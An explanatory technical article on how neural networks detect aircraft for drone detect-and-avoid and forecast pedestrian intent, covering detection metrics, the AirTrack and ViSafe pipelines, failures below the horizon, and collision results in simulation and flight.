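# Neural networks that detect aircraft and predict human intent: how they fail and how far they can be verified

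## What do these systems have to do, and what counts as a failure?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the program's outputs on a collection of examples come close to the answers people want. Engineers now use neural networks for two jobs in vehicles that steer themselves or help a human steer: finding other aircraft in camera images, and forecasting what pedestrians, drivers and pilots will do over the next few seconds. In both jobs, the output goes to a moving vehicle, often a fast one, so an error can kill people.

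Aviation handled the first job long before neural networks were used for it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes several layers of protection. Rules on routes and altitudes keep flights apart at the planning stage, air traffic controllers or pilots watching for other aircraft keep them apart in the sky, and automatic equipment acts mainly in the final minute before an impending collision. The *ownship* is the aircraft that carries the equipment, and the *intruder* is the aircraft it must avoid. *Detect and avoid* is the ability to sense other air traffic and manoeuvre to stay clear of it.

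### Why aircraft need cameras

Airliners detect each other by radio. The collision avoidance equipment on one aircraft sends a signal, a transponder on the other replies with its identity and altitude, and the delay of the reply gives the distance. Many aircraft also carry ADS-B transmitters, which regularly broadcast the aircraft's position. Both methods depend on the other aircraft transmitting, but Katz and colleagues point out that gliders and ultralights may have no transponder. An aircraft that does not broadcast its position is *non-cooperative*, and the ownship (the aircraft trying to detect it) has to find it by camera, radar or eye.

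A large aircraft can carry a radar to detect other aircraft. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) consider radars and transponders unsuitable for small drones, which have tight limits on size, weight, power and cost. Their system, ViSafe, fits six cameras and a computer into a payload of about 1.6 kg.

Even 1.6 kg of detect-and-avoid equipment is a lot for a delivery drone, and operators disagree about whether the law should require such equipment. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has proposed requiring drones to detect and avoid non-cooperative aircraft in the controlled airspace around busy airports and over the most densely populated areas. Among delivery companies, Amazon Prime Air called detect and avoid essential for every drone under the new rule, while Wing opposed a mandate for non-cooperative traffic because of the added weight and complexity, according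 to Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch*. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent its final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, before the text was public.

### From one image to one manoeuvre

Suppose a small drone fitted with the ViSafe equipment is cruising as a light aircraft comes towards it. The software starts from two consecutive greyscale images of 1,224 by 1,024 pixels. A first network estimates how far the picture shifted because the drone moved, and the software aligns the two images so that any remaining motion belongs to other objects. A second network, the detector, marks likely aircraft and outputs a centre point, the size of a surrounding box and an estimated distance for each. A third, smaller network then classifies the image patch around each candidate as aircraft or not, which removes many false alarms.

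A single detection only locates an object in one image, so the software joins detections from successive images into a *track*, the history of one object. A Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time) uses the track to estimate the object's position and velocity. ViSafe then makes a simple forecast that the intruder will hold its present speed and heading and will not react to the drone. If this forecast brings the two aircraft too close together, the controller computes the smallest change to the planned flight that keeps them apart, and the autopilot carries it out.

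When the drone turns, its cameras point in a new direction, which changes the images that guide its next manoeuvre. This cycle is called the *closed loop*. ViSafe runs its detector eight times a second and its controller fifty times a second.

The system has to act quickly. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that an intruder must span about 14 pixels before their detector can track it reliably. For the intruder in their flight tests, a fast fixed-wing drone, this meant a range of 525 metres, which left 13 seconds at a closing speed of 40 metres per second. Amazon's margins look similar. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) puts the reliable range for traffic without ADS-B below one kilometre, and the avoidance manoeuvre takes several seconds to move the drone a few tens of metres sideways.

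A car approaching a person at the kerb starts with the same steps as an aircraft system. The detector puts a box around the person, and the tracker estimates her position and velocity, which is zero because she is standing still. The constant-velocity forecast used for aircraft is inadequate here because it predicts that she will keep standing. A car that relied on it would pass every standing pedestrian at full speed until one stepped out.

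The forecasting network has to estimate the pedestrian's *intention*, what she means to do, from cues such as her posture, the direction of her gaze and her distance from the edge. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists pedestrians' intent and distance among the quantities that networks estimate for a controller. The intention feeds a *trajectory forecast*, a prediction of where she will be over the next few seconds, which the car uses to decide whether to brake or drive on. But she is watching the car too, and if it slows down she may take that as a signal to cross. The forecast therefore can't assume that she ignores the car. That assumption is tolerable for a drone near a light aircraft, because the pilot has probably not noticed the drone.

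### How a detector learns, and how engineers score it

Training a detector requires images labelled with the correct answers. For *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) used a flight simulator to produce 72,000 images of intruder aircraft, covering six kinds of cloud cover, three aircraft types and four regions of the United States. Because the simulator holds the true position of every aircraft, their software could draw a box around each one automatically. Real footage is harder to label, but a lot of it is available. In *Vision-based Aircraft Detection and Tracking for Detect-and-Avoid*, Ghosh (2022) trained networks on a labelled Amazon dataset of more than 3.3 million images.

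During training, the network outputs boxes for an image, a formula measures how far they are from the labelled boxes, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down a rule for what an aircraft looks like. The AVOIDDS detector has 11.2 million parameters, and a hundred passes through its training images took 73 hours on one graphics card.

The network gives each box a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1. The score resembles a probability, but ordinary training does not guarantee that nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 contain an aircraft. An engineer chooses a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. The system can still make two kinds of error. A *miss*, or false negative, is an aircraft that the system fails to report. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a report of an aircraft that is not there.

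The table gives invented counts for one detector at three thresholds, on test images that contain 200 aircraft. *Recall* is the share of real aircraft that the detector reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real aircraft.

| Threshold | Aircraft reported | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 | 10 | 190 | 190/200 = 0.95 | 190/380 = 0.50 |
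| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160/200 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/100 = 1.00 |

A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough. A common rule requires the overlap to be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so no single row describes the detector. *Average precision* summarises all the rows as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over every threshold. With only these three points, and precision held constant between them, the area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.815. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of average precision over the object classes, and in some versions over several overlap rules as well.

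A detector with a higher mAP can still miss more aircraft. The main detector of Smyers and colleagues had an mAP of 0.866, a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.907. They trained a second detector on a much smaller set of images, all from Palo Alto and with little cloud. Its mAP was only 0.764 and its precision was 0.884, but its recall was 0.928, so it missed fewer aircraft. Each recall was measured at one threshold, and a lower threshold might have raised the main detector's recall enough to close the gap. Whether the second detector is better depends on how much harm false alarms do. An unnecessary swerve is usually less harmful than a collision, but Katz and colleagues warn that nuisance alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust in the equipment.

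### From misses to near collisions

These scores count each image separately. In flight, a miss delays detection by an eighth of a second if the system detects the intruder in the next image, but an unbroken run of misses on one intruder can use up all 13 seconds. Aviation engineers therefore also look at how the encounter ends.

Studies of these systems seldom count actual collisions, which are too rare for good statistics even in simulation, as *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* (2020) explains. They usually count *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs) instead, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these distances to pilots' estimates in about 4,500 near misses from 1968, and questions whether they suit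 drones with a wingspan of a metre or less.

The *risk ratio* measures how much good an avoidance system does:

$$R(P) = \frac{C(P)}{C(P_0)}$$

Here $C(P)$ is the number of encounters that end in a collision, or in an NMAC if that is the chosen threshold, when the ownship follows avoidance policy $P$. $C(P_0)$ is the number when it flies the same encounters without avoiding. A ratio of 0 means that the system prevented every collision or NMAC, and a ratio of 1 means that it did not reduce their number. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) reports that the industry standard ASTM F3442 specifies an NMAC risk ratio of 0.30 for drones that meet crewed aircraft without ADS-B. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that the radio-based system on airliners cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft has it, which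 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.125.

Callari and colleagues analysed 10,000 simulated encounters. Without avoidance, 980 ended in a collision. When the aircraft steered directly away from the point where the software predicted the intruder would pass, 81 ended in a collision, giving a risk ratio of 8.3%. The manoeuvre caused 48 of those 81 collisions.

The second policy allows for the fact that cameras measure an intruder's direction well but its distance badly. The resulting errors lie mostly within one plane, so the policy steers the drone away from that whole plane. This left 34 collisions (3.5%), 9 of them caused by the manoeuvre. But when the drone had only half as much room to climb or descend, the simple policy became the better one, at 8.8% against 12.7% for the second. The simulated intruders and the sensing were the same throughout, so a risk ratio measures the performance of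 the whole system, not of the detector alone.

These percentages also do not show that the Amazon drone beats the 0.30 standard tenfold. For most intruders, the study counted a collision only inside a cylinder with a radius of 7 metres, far smaller than the NMAC volume. It also used a statistical model of the detector's errors instead of camera images.

### A stop sign, an aircraft and an intention

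Stop-sign detection is a useful comparison for both tasks because almost everything about it makes detection easier. Regulations fix the sign's shape and colour. It stands beside the road at a junction, often one already on the car's map, and grows steadily larger in the image as the car approaches. Detectors can still miss a sign behind a branch or under graffiti, but anyone who looks at the image can agree that the sign was there and the network missed it.

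Detecting a distant aircraft has an agreed right answer, but it lacks most of the other conditions that make recognition easier. The aircraft may appear anywhere in the field of view, at any angle, against cloud or forest. An aircraft fourteen pixels wide spans about one hundredth of the width of a ViSafe image, and by the time it is large enough to be obvious, the drone may have no room left to avoid it. An aircraft on a collision course also hardly moves across the image, so motion gives little help in detecting it.

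Predictions of human intent have no agreed correct answer to be scored against. A labeller can draw a box around a woman at the kerb but cannot see whether she wants to cross, so the dataset can record only what she did next. If she meant to cross but held back because a car was coming too fast, the dataset records the same behaviour as it would for someone waiting for a friend. A prediction that she would cross then counts as a false alarm, although it may have been right about her intention. This makes it hard to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a component must do, and without one there is nothing definite to check the network against.

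### Four ways of checking

*Testing* means running the system on a sample of images, simulated encounters or real flights and counting the failures. It works on complete vehicles but, as Mitra and colleagues stress, it gives no guarantee about cases outside the sample.

*Falsification* is an automated search for inputs or scenarios in which the system fails. Many such searches treat the system as a black box. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains that these searches scale to large networks but give no formal guarantees. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system has none.

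*Formal verification* proves mathematically that the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. It offers the strongest assurance of the four if the specification and the set capture what matters, but it is the hardest to carry out on networks with millions of parameters.

*Runtime monitoring* uses a separate program to compare the running system's behaviour with a specification. The program can raise an alarm or hand over to a safer controller. However, Mitra and colleagues note that in a vehicle that relies on cameras, the monitor usually has access only to the network's estimate of the world, not the true state. If the detector has missed an aircraft, that estimate doesn't include it.

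## Why does a neural network miss an aircraft that is in plain view?

A distant aircraft is hard for a network to detect because it covers only a few pixels, is often barely darker or lighter than its background, and stays almost still in the picture if it is going to hit the ownship. Engineers have built extra stages around the basic detector to deal with these difficulties, and they help. But AirTrack, the detection system inside ViSafe, still missed more than half of the labelled aircraft in its developers' tests, mostly at long range.

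### From fourteen pixels to thirteen seconds

ViSafe's 13 seconds of warning against a fast drone come from a short calculation. In a simple camera model, an object of size $l$ at distance $d$ spans

$$w = \frac{f\,l}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. Doubling the distance halves the number of pixels. Kapoor and colleagues derived their 14-pixel limit from a Bell 407 helicopter with a frontal diagonal (roughly its corner-to-corner size, seen head-on) of 4.27 metres, which the system could track with a probability of 95% at that size. With their lens, this gives a maximum range of

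$$d_{\max} = \frac{f\,l}{14} \approx 163.2\,l$$

so $f$ is about 2,285 pixels. The helicopter's range comes to 697 metres. Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *AirTrack*, reported nearly the same limit: their system tracked at least 95% of aircraft out to 700 metres.

Two drones played the intruder in ViSafe's flight tests. The formula gives a detection range of 287 metres for the six-rotor drone (about 1.8 metres across the diagonal) and 525 metres for the fixed-wing drone (about 3.2 metres). Flying head-on, the six-rotor drone closed at 20 metres per second and the fixed-wing drone at 40, which leaves a similar time to react, 287/20 ≈ 14 seconds and 525/40 ≈ 13 seconds. Nikhil Keetha, one of ViSafe's developers, described to Lindahl (2025) a case with less time, in which the system must find a 10-pixel speck half a kilometre away and steer clear in under ten seconds.

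The intruder also grows slowly in the image at first. The fixed-wing drone spans 14 pixels with 13 seconds to go, and about half of that time passes before it doubles to 28 pixels, with 6.6 seconds left. It reaches 56 pixels with 3.3 seconds left.

The formula includes no property of the intruder except its size, so the result is best treated as a range for favourable conditions. Ghosh and colleagues measured the 700 metres on recordings in which most aircraft appeared against the sky, and a grey drone over a grey car park could easily need more than 14 pixels to be detected. A longer lens would raise $f$ and extend the range in proportion, but it would also narrow each camera's field of view. ViSafe already needs six cameras to cover 220 degrees horizontally and 48 degrees vertically.

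### What a network loses when the aircraft is tiny

Most image networks shrink the picture as they process it, losing fine detail but gaining a wider view of the scene. AirTrack's detector produces one set of outputs for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so an aircraft 14 pixels across spans fewer than two blocks. The smallest labelled aircraft in its training data cover 4 pixels, a sixteenth of one block. At that size in the image, an aircraft has no recognisable wings or tail, and a bird closer to the camera can look much the same.

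Shrinking the image before it reaches the network makes this worse. For *LRDDv3*, Peterson, Mayers and colleagues (2026) filmed small drones from other drones in 4K video, which is 3,840 pixels wide. They trained the same general-purpose detector twice, once on images reduced to 640 pixels wide and once on images reduced to 1,920. A drone that spanned 14 pixels in the original video spans just over 2 at the smaller size and 7 at the larger. Mean average precision was 0.543 with the smaller images and 0.822 with the larger ones. The only other reported change was the number of images the computer processed at once, so most of the gain very likely came from the extra pixels. Larger images need more computation, though, which is a constraint when a drone has to carry its own computer.

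Tiny boxes also distort the score. Suppose the labelled box is 4 by 4 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size, one pixel too far right and one pixel too low. The two boxes share 9 pixels and together cover 23, so their overlap is 9/23, or about 0.39. The usual rule requires an overlap of at least 0.5, so this detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a controller could use it. If both boxes were 40 by 40 pixels, the same error would leave an overlap of about 0.91.

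### Faint against the sky, lost against the ground

An aircraft that covers enough pixels can still be hard to distinguish from its background. For *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021), Martin, Riseley and Ford filmed a light aeroplane 15 times as it flew towards a camera on the ground at an Australian airport. Sometimes it first appeared as a dark dot, and sometimes as a pale one because its lights or reflected sunlight made it brighter than the sky. In some recordings the landing lights were visible while haze or cloud still hid the rest of the aircraft. In one recording the aeroplane looked much like the clouds next to it, and in another it switched between dim and bright. At some point during such a switch, the aeroplane is about as bright as the sky and has almost no contrast with it.

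An aircraft flying lower than the ownship usually appears against the ground, which is full of small, sharp-edged things such as roofs, cars and gaps between trees. When Molloy, Ford and Mejias took on ground clutter in *Detection of aircraft below the horizon for vision-based detect and avoid*, they described detection against the sky as already reliable. Smyers and colleagues credit neural networks with overcoming the difficulty older methods had below the horizon.

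AirTrack still misses more aircraft below the horizon than above it. Ghosh and colleagues tested it with the final false-alarm filter switched off and found a recall of 0.63 above the horizon and 0.38 below. Precision was 0.94 in both cases, so a reported detection was equally likely to be correct. Lowering the confidence threshold could recover some of the missed aircraft, but it would also add false alarms, and these were already about 40% more frequent per image below the horizon than above it. ViSafe's simulated flights showed the same weakness, with far more near collisions when the intruder was below the horizon.

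### The aircraft that will hit you stands still

Movement is normally a good way to pick out a small object from a busy background. Many older systems detected it by subtracting one image from the next and looking for what had changed. This method fails for an aircraft on a collision course, because the aircraft's direction from the camera stays nearly constant and so it barely moves in the image.

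Let $\mathbf{r}(t)$ be the intruder's position relative to the ownship. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed and collide at time $T$, then

$$\mathbf{r}(t) = \mathbf{r}(0)\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

As an intruder on a collision course gets closer, its direction from the camera doesn't change. It therefore stays at one point in the image until just before impact, when it suddenly appears much larger.

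An aircraft that will pass safely does drift across the image. If it will miss by a distance $m$, its direction changes at the rate

$$\omega = \frac{v\,m}{d^2}$$

in radians per second, where $v$ is the speed of one aircraft relative to the other and $d$ is the present distance. Take ViSafe's fast drone at 525 metres, with images arriving eight times a second. If it will pass 300 metres away, it moves about 12 pixels between images. If it will pass 30 metres away, it moves about 1 pixel. If it is going to hit, it doesn't move at all. A detector that relies on movement therefore works best on harmless traffic.

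The motion of the aircraft carrying the camera hides these small shifts. When a drone turns at only one degree per second, the whole picture moves about 5 pixels between images, four times as far as the intruder that will pass 30 metres away. Drones also shake in the wind. In *Toward Efficient Detection and Tracking for Tiny Airborne Object*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues list erratic camera movement as one of the main obstacles to steady tracking.

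In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, James, Ford and Molloy (2019) trained a network on how aircraft look so that it could find aircraft with no motion relative to the background. Appearance also helps a network avoid mistaking a moving lorry for an aircraft, and James and colleagues wanted their system to reject moving ground vehicles too. But this approach is limited when an aircraft fills only a few faint pixels, because they don't show what it looks like.

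A third source of evidence is time, since a speck too faint to trust in one image may become convincing if it stays in the same place for fifty. Martin and colleagues tested a detector that uses this evidence, based on a statistical filter rather than a neural network, on their seven recordings of a single aeroplane. It first detected the aeroplane at 1,635 metres on average, without a false alarm. This figure is not comparable with AirTrack's 700 metres, because Martin and colleagues' camera stood on a tripod, they tuned the threshold on the same recordings, and detecting an aeroplane once is easier than holding a track 95% of the time.

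### AirTrack, stage by stage

Carnegie Mellon researchers built AirTrack as a sequence of networks, each meant to correct a particular weakness. The order follows that of older, hand-designed systems, which, according to *Vision-based Aircraft Detection and Tracking for Detect-and-Avoid*, estimate the camera's motion, separate objects from the background, and then filter over time.

**Frame alignment** corrects for the camera's movement between images. A network estimates the shift between two images from a crop of the lower middle of the picture, because the sky has too little texture to show a shift. It also outputs a confidence score for each estimate, and the software discards estimates with low scores. The developers trained this network mostly on single images that they had distorted by known amounts, so they didn't have to measure the correct shifts. Alignment makes an aircraft crossing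 the view stand out, but it does little for one on a collision course, which stays lined up with the distant background and, 13 seconds before impact, grows by only about a tenth of a pixel from one image to the next.

The first detector has to find an aircraft that may cover only a few of an image's five million pixels. General-purpose detectors did badly at this. In the developers' tests, the widely used YOLOv5 reached a recall of 0.33, against 0.48 for AirTrack before its final filter. AirTrack instead produces a *heatmap*, a grid of scores for how likely each location is to be the centre of an aircraft. It takes in the image at full resolution and uses a network that keeps a detailed copy of the image alongside the shrunken ones.

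Almost every location in a heatmap is empty, which causes a problem in training. The developers trained on crops of 512 by 512 pixels, each of which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores. Suppose a crop contains one aircraft, and the network gives its location a score of 0.5 and every other location a score of 0.01. The ordinary error formula penalises a score $p$ by $-\ln p$ at the aircraft and $-\ln(1-p)$ elsewhere, so the aircraft contributes 0.69 to the error and the empty locations together contribute 41. Training would then mostly lower the scores of empty locations, which are already close to zero.

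AirTrack uses a modified formula called *focal loss*, which multiplies each penalty by a factor that shrinks when the score is already nearly right. With an illustrative exponent of 2, the factor is $(1-p)^2$ at the aircraft and $p^2$ elsewhere. The contributions become 0.17 and 0.004, so most of the penalty now comes from the aircraft. The developers also drew the target for each aircraft at least 3 by 3 cells in size, because a distant one would otherwise mark only a single point on the heatmap.

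**The second detector** examines only small parts of the image because a computer that a drone can lift can't run a large network on five million pixels several times a second. AirTrack cuts out a 512-by-512 crop around each of the four highest peaks in the heatmap and runs a larger network on those crops alone. If an aircraft is flying over a town and four rooftops produce higher peaks, the larger network never processes the aircraft.

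**The false-alarm classifier** removes false detections from the detectors' output. The developers trained it on the detectors' mistakes, and they can retrain it quickly when the system encounters a new kind of clutter, without changing the larger networks. In their tests, it cut false alarms from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image, or from about 400 to about 65 an hour at ten images a second. It also rejected some real aircraft, which lowered recall from 0.478 to 0.463.

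**Tracking** repairs the gaps between detections. For each aircraft, the detector also predicts where its centre was in the previous image, and the software joins the new detection to a track that ends close to that point. Many trackers match boxes by their overlap instead, which works poorly for tiny boxes because, as above, an error of one pixel can spoil the overlap. The tracker then estimates how long remains until the closest approach from how fast the box grows:

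$$t_{\text{CPA}} = \frac{t_j - t_i}{\sqrt{a_j/a_i} - 1}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the areas of the box at times $t_i$ and $t_j$. For ViSafe's fast drone, a width of 14 pixels grows to 15.15 after one second, which correctly gives 12 seconds remaining. If the second width is wrong by one pixel, the formula gives either 6.5 seconds or 91. The Kalman filter smooths such errors by averaging over many images, which uses up some of the warning time.

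AirTrack uses history only in this last stage, after the detector has reported something in a single pair of images. An aircraft too faint to cross the threshold in any pair never starts a track, however long it stays in view. Some older systems used *track-before-detect*, which accumulates faint evidence before deciding whether something is there. Martin and colleagues point out that a network does not simply learn to do the same because it is hard to train one to connect events many images apart.

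### What the training data leave out

AirTrack was trained on Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking* dataset, which probably accounts for some of its misses. According to AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, the competition for which Amazon released the data, high-resolution cameras recorded planned encounters between two aircraft carrying sensors. The dataset has about 5,000 flight sequences of two minutes each, 164 hours in all, in greyscale images of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels. The labelled aircraft cover 4 to 1,000 pixels, according to Ghosh and colleagues, and half of the recorded distances are between 600 and 2,000 metres. These sizes and distances explain how a system can track 95% of aircraft within 700 metres and still have an overall recall below one half.

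About 80% of the aircraft in the dataset are above the horizon, 19% are below it and 1% are on it. In the simplest kind of collision, the intruder flies level at the ownship's altitude and appears close to the skyline, where the background changes from sky to ground. The dataset has very few examples of this case. Poor weather is also scarce. Visibility is good in 69% of the sequences and poor in only 5%.

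The imbalance affects both training and scoring. During training, the network gets about four corrections from aircraft against the sky for every one from aircraft against the ground. During scoring, overall recall mostly reflects the more common sky cases. The detector's recall is 0.63 against the sky and 0.38 against the ground, so its overall recall is about 0.58 on a test set with the dataset's mix, but 0.38 on one made up entirely of low-flying intruders. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from too few examples and how much from clutter itself. Retraining on equal numbers of sky and ground examples would test this directly.

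A network can also learn a *shortcut*: a feature that goes along with aircraft in the training images but has nothing to do with being an aircraft. If most training aircraft are dark specks on smooth, pale backgrounds, the network can reduce its training error by looking for that pattern, and nothing in the training procedure discourages this. Movement can be a shortcut as well. Martin and colleagues expect that detectors trained on moving targets would likely fail on an aircraft that stands still in the image, as one on a collision course tends to. This is a prediction from the geometry, not a test result, but it matters because collision-course footage is rare. Filming it from the air would mean flying two aircraft at each other, so Martin and colleagues put their camera on the ground.

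Shortcuts are hard to find with a test set from the same source as the training data, because they work there too. Testing on images from a different source is a cruder check, but the results are more realistic. Peterson and colleagues trained one type of detector on four different collections of drone images and tested each version on a fifth, called Det-Fly. The mean average precision ranged from 0.330 to 0.485, so the choice of training images made a large difference. A specialised detector has reached 0.966 on Det-Fly, according to the same paper.

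Shortcuts do not appear to explain the whole gap. Peterson and colleagues shrank the images to 640 pixels for this comparison, and their own detector then scored only 0.543 on images from its own collection. Its score fell by about 0.06 on unfamiliar images, much less than it fell from the loss of resolution. Their collection is also an easy test of unfamiliarity, since every target drone in it was made by DJI. Its labels cover 93,652 drones, 6,031 birds and 722 aeroplanes, so a network trained on it gets fairly little training in telling a drone from a bird.

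Engineers can test for shortcuts directly with a simulator such as the one Smyers and colleagues built. They can render the same aircraft at the same distance against sky and then against forest, or moving and then still, and change nothing else. If the network stops detecting the aircraft when only the background changes, it was relying on the background.

### Would a pilot have seen it?

A pilot looking straight at the intruding drone against a clear sky would easily see it at the edge of ViSafe's reliable range. The drone's size-to-distance ratio there is 1 to 163, so it spans about 0.35 degrees, two thirds of the apparent width of the full moon. Normal eyesight resolves detail about twenty times finer than that.

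For a pilot, the difficulty is looking in the right place at the right time. Human vision is sharp only within a degree or two of where the eyes are pointed, and the rest of the visual field is much better at noticing movement than detail. But Martin and colleagues note that an aircraft on a collision course stays fixed at one place on the windscreen. A pilot has to find it by deliberately scanning the sky between reading instruments and talking on the radio, and a window frame can hide an aircraft that never moves out from behind it.

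Unlike a pilot, a camera records its whole field of view with nearly even sharpness and does not get tired or distracted. The computer processing the video may not keep up, though. ViSafe ran its detector on video from only two of its six cameras at a time. Martin and colleagues mention an implied regulatory requirement that a drone avoid collisions at least as well as a human pilot. That standard is hard to convert into a number of pixels, because a pilot's detection range depends so much on where the pilot is looking. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest using machine vision to alert pilots to traffic. The camera would search, and a pilot who knew where to look could judge whether the speck was an aircraft.

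## How often do aircraft detectors miss, and which misses lead to collisions?

AirTrack's recall of less than one half is calculated from single images, so it does not show how often a whole encounter goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues measured this by running encounters with ViSafe in simulation and in real flight, and counting those in which the two aircraft came too close.

### ViSafe above and below the horizon

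For the simulated encounters, the researchers built a computer model of their test airfield from satellite images, terrain maps and building data. The simulator rendered the view from the drone's cameras and sent the images to the detection software, which ran on the same kind of computer that the real drone carries. The intruder, another small drone, approached head-on, crossed the first drone's path at right angles, or flew slowly ahead while the first drone caught up from behind. The researchers placed the intruder above the horizon in half of the encounters and below it in the other half, and they used ten combinations of cloud and time of day. This gave 60 scenarios with 200 encounters in each, or 12,000 encounters.

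All 12,000 encounters would have broken the separation limit if the drone had kept to its planned path. With ViSafe running, 6,071 still did. The table gives these counts and those from real flights of the same encounters.

| Encounter | Violations in simulation | Violations in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
| Intruder below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 |
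| Head-on | 2,213 of 4,000 (55%) | 2 of 4 |
| Overtaking | 1,759 of 4,000 (44%) | 1 of 4 |
| Crossing | 2,099 of 4,000 (52%) | 1 of 4 |

ViSafe prevented about half of the simulated violations overall. It prevented nine in ten when the intruder was above the horizon, but fewer than one in ten when the intruder was below it. The intruder's direction of approach mattered far less than its position relative to the horizon.

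The separation limit was a horizontal distance much shorter than the usual 500 feet (152 metres). In the simulated encounters above the horizon, the drones passed 51 metres apart on average, and nine in ten of those passes counted as safe. The results therefore cannot be compared with the ASTM risk ratio of 0.30, which concerns crewed aircraft and a much larger volume of air.

ViSafe widened the average closest approach from 31 metres to 51 when the intruder was above the horizon, but only from 29 metres to 30 when it was below. The drone can hardly have left its path in most of the below-horizon encounters. Kapoor and colleagues explain that AirTrack fails to establish a steady track when the background behind the intruder changes quickly. ViSafe's controller uses a control barrier function, a mathematical rule for staying out of unsafe positions, but it can't apply the rule to an intruder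 that has no track.

A moderate difference in recall, such as AirTrack's 0.63 above the horizon and 0.38 below it, can produce a difference this large in outcomes. Suppose that a system needed five detections in a row before it could act, and that every image were an independent trial. With recall $p$, the average wait would be

$$\frac{p^{-5}-1}{1-p}$$

images. At a recall of 0.63 this comes to about 25 images, or 3 seconds at eight images a second. At 0.38 it comes to about 202 images, or 25 seconds, nearly twice the 13 seconds of warning that ViSafe gets against a fast drone. ViSafe starts a track from a single detection and then has to keep it going, so these are not its real waiting times. But any system that depends on repeated detections will magnify a difference in recall in this way.

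### What seventeen flights can show

Besides the twelve flights in the table, the researchers flew three head-on encounters at a second site and two against a faster fixed-wing drone, closing at 144 km/h. None of these five encounters violated the separation limit. Unlike the simulation, the flights had real light, wind and terrain. All four violations in flight happened below the horizon, where most of the simulated failures also occurred.

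Seventeen encounters are too few to establish a failure rate, though. Six flights above the horizon without a violation don't rule out a true violation rate of 39%, because at that rate six flights in a row would still go well about one time in twenty ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$). By the same reasoning, the two high-speed flights don't rule out a rate of about 78%.

Kapoor and colleagues found a lower risk in flight than in simulation, and they take this as a sign that the simulator's estimate is conservative. They may be right, but at the simulated rate of 10%, six flights without a violation would happen by chance more than half the time. The printed rates also sometimes disagree with the counts beside them, and the counts are the better guide. For example, two violations in four head-on flights appear as a probability of 0.33.

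### A detector with higher recall and more near collisions

An older study, by Smyers and colleagues in 2023, measured both recall and encounter outcomes for the same detectors. They connected each of their two AVOIDDS detectors, the main one and the one trained on only about 7,000 images from Palo Alto, to a collision avoidance controller that could command the aircraft to climb or descend.

The 8,640 test encounters ran in the flight simulator that had produced the images. Both aircraft flew straight, at 60 to 70 metres per second, on nearly head-on paths. Without avoidance, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by the usual thresholds of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Whenever the detector reported the intruder, the simulator gave the controller the intruder's position, so errors in estimating distance from the image did not affect the results.

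| Detector and intruder | Recall on test images | Encounters ending in an NMAC | Time with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector, all aircraft | 0.907 | 14.3% | 18.7% |
| Second detector, all aircraft | 0.928 | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| Main detector, Boeing 737-800 | 0.988 | 14.1% | 28.0% |
| Main detector, King Air C90 | 0.897 | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Main detector, Cessna Skyhawk | 0.844 | 15.7% | 12.4% |

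In 8,640 encounters, about 1,236 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) still occurred with the main detector. The second detector had higher recall, but about 190 more NMACs occurred with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Smyers and colleagues do not explain this reversal. One likely reason is that in the test images the intruder may face in any direction and is usually within a few hundred metres, whereas in the encounters it approaches nearly head-on from about 5 kilometres away. A detector can therefore do better on the test images but worse in the encounters. Near Reno, where the second detector had no training images, it had higher recall than the main detector (0.922 against 0.912), but more of its encounters ended in an NMAC (18.0% against 14.1%).

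Mean average precision was a better guide than recall in this comparison. The main detector had the highest score, and conditions with higher scores generally had fewer NMACs. However, mean average precision was no better than recall at predicting which aircraft would be safest to meet. The Boeing had by far the highest score of the three, but its NMAC rate fell between those of the other two.

### Ten misses in a row

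With a recall of 0.907, the main detector missed 9.3% of the aircraft in the test images. If every miss were independent of the one before, the chance of ten in a row would be

$$0.093^{10} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about 5 in 100 billion. At eight images a second, ten misses take just over a second. On this reasoning, a detector would effectively never miss an intruder for the whole of a 13-second approach.

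The reasoning fails because successive images show almost the same scene. If haze, a cluttered hillside or an awkward viewing angle causes a miss in one image, the same cause is probably still there an eighth of a second later.

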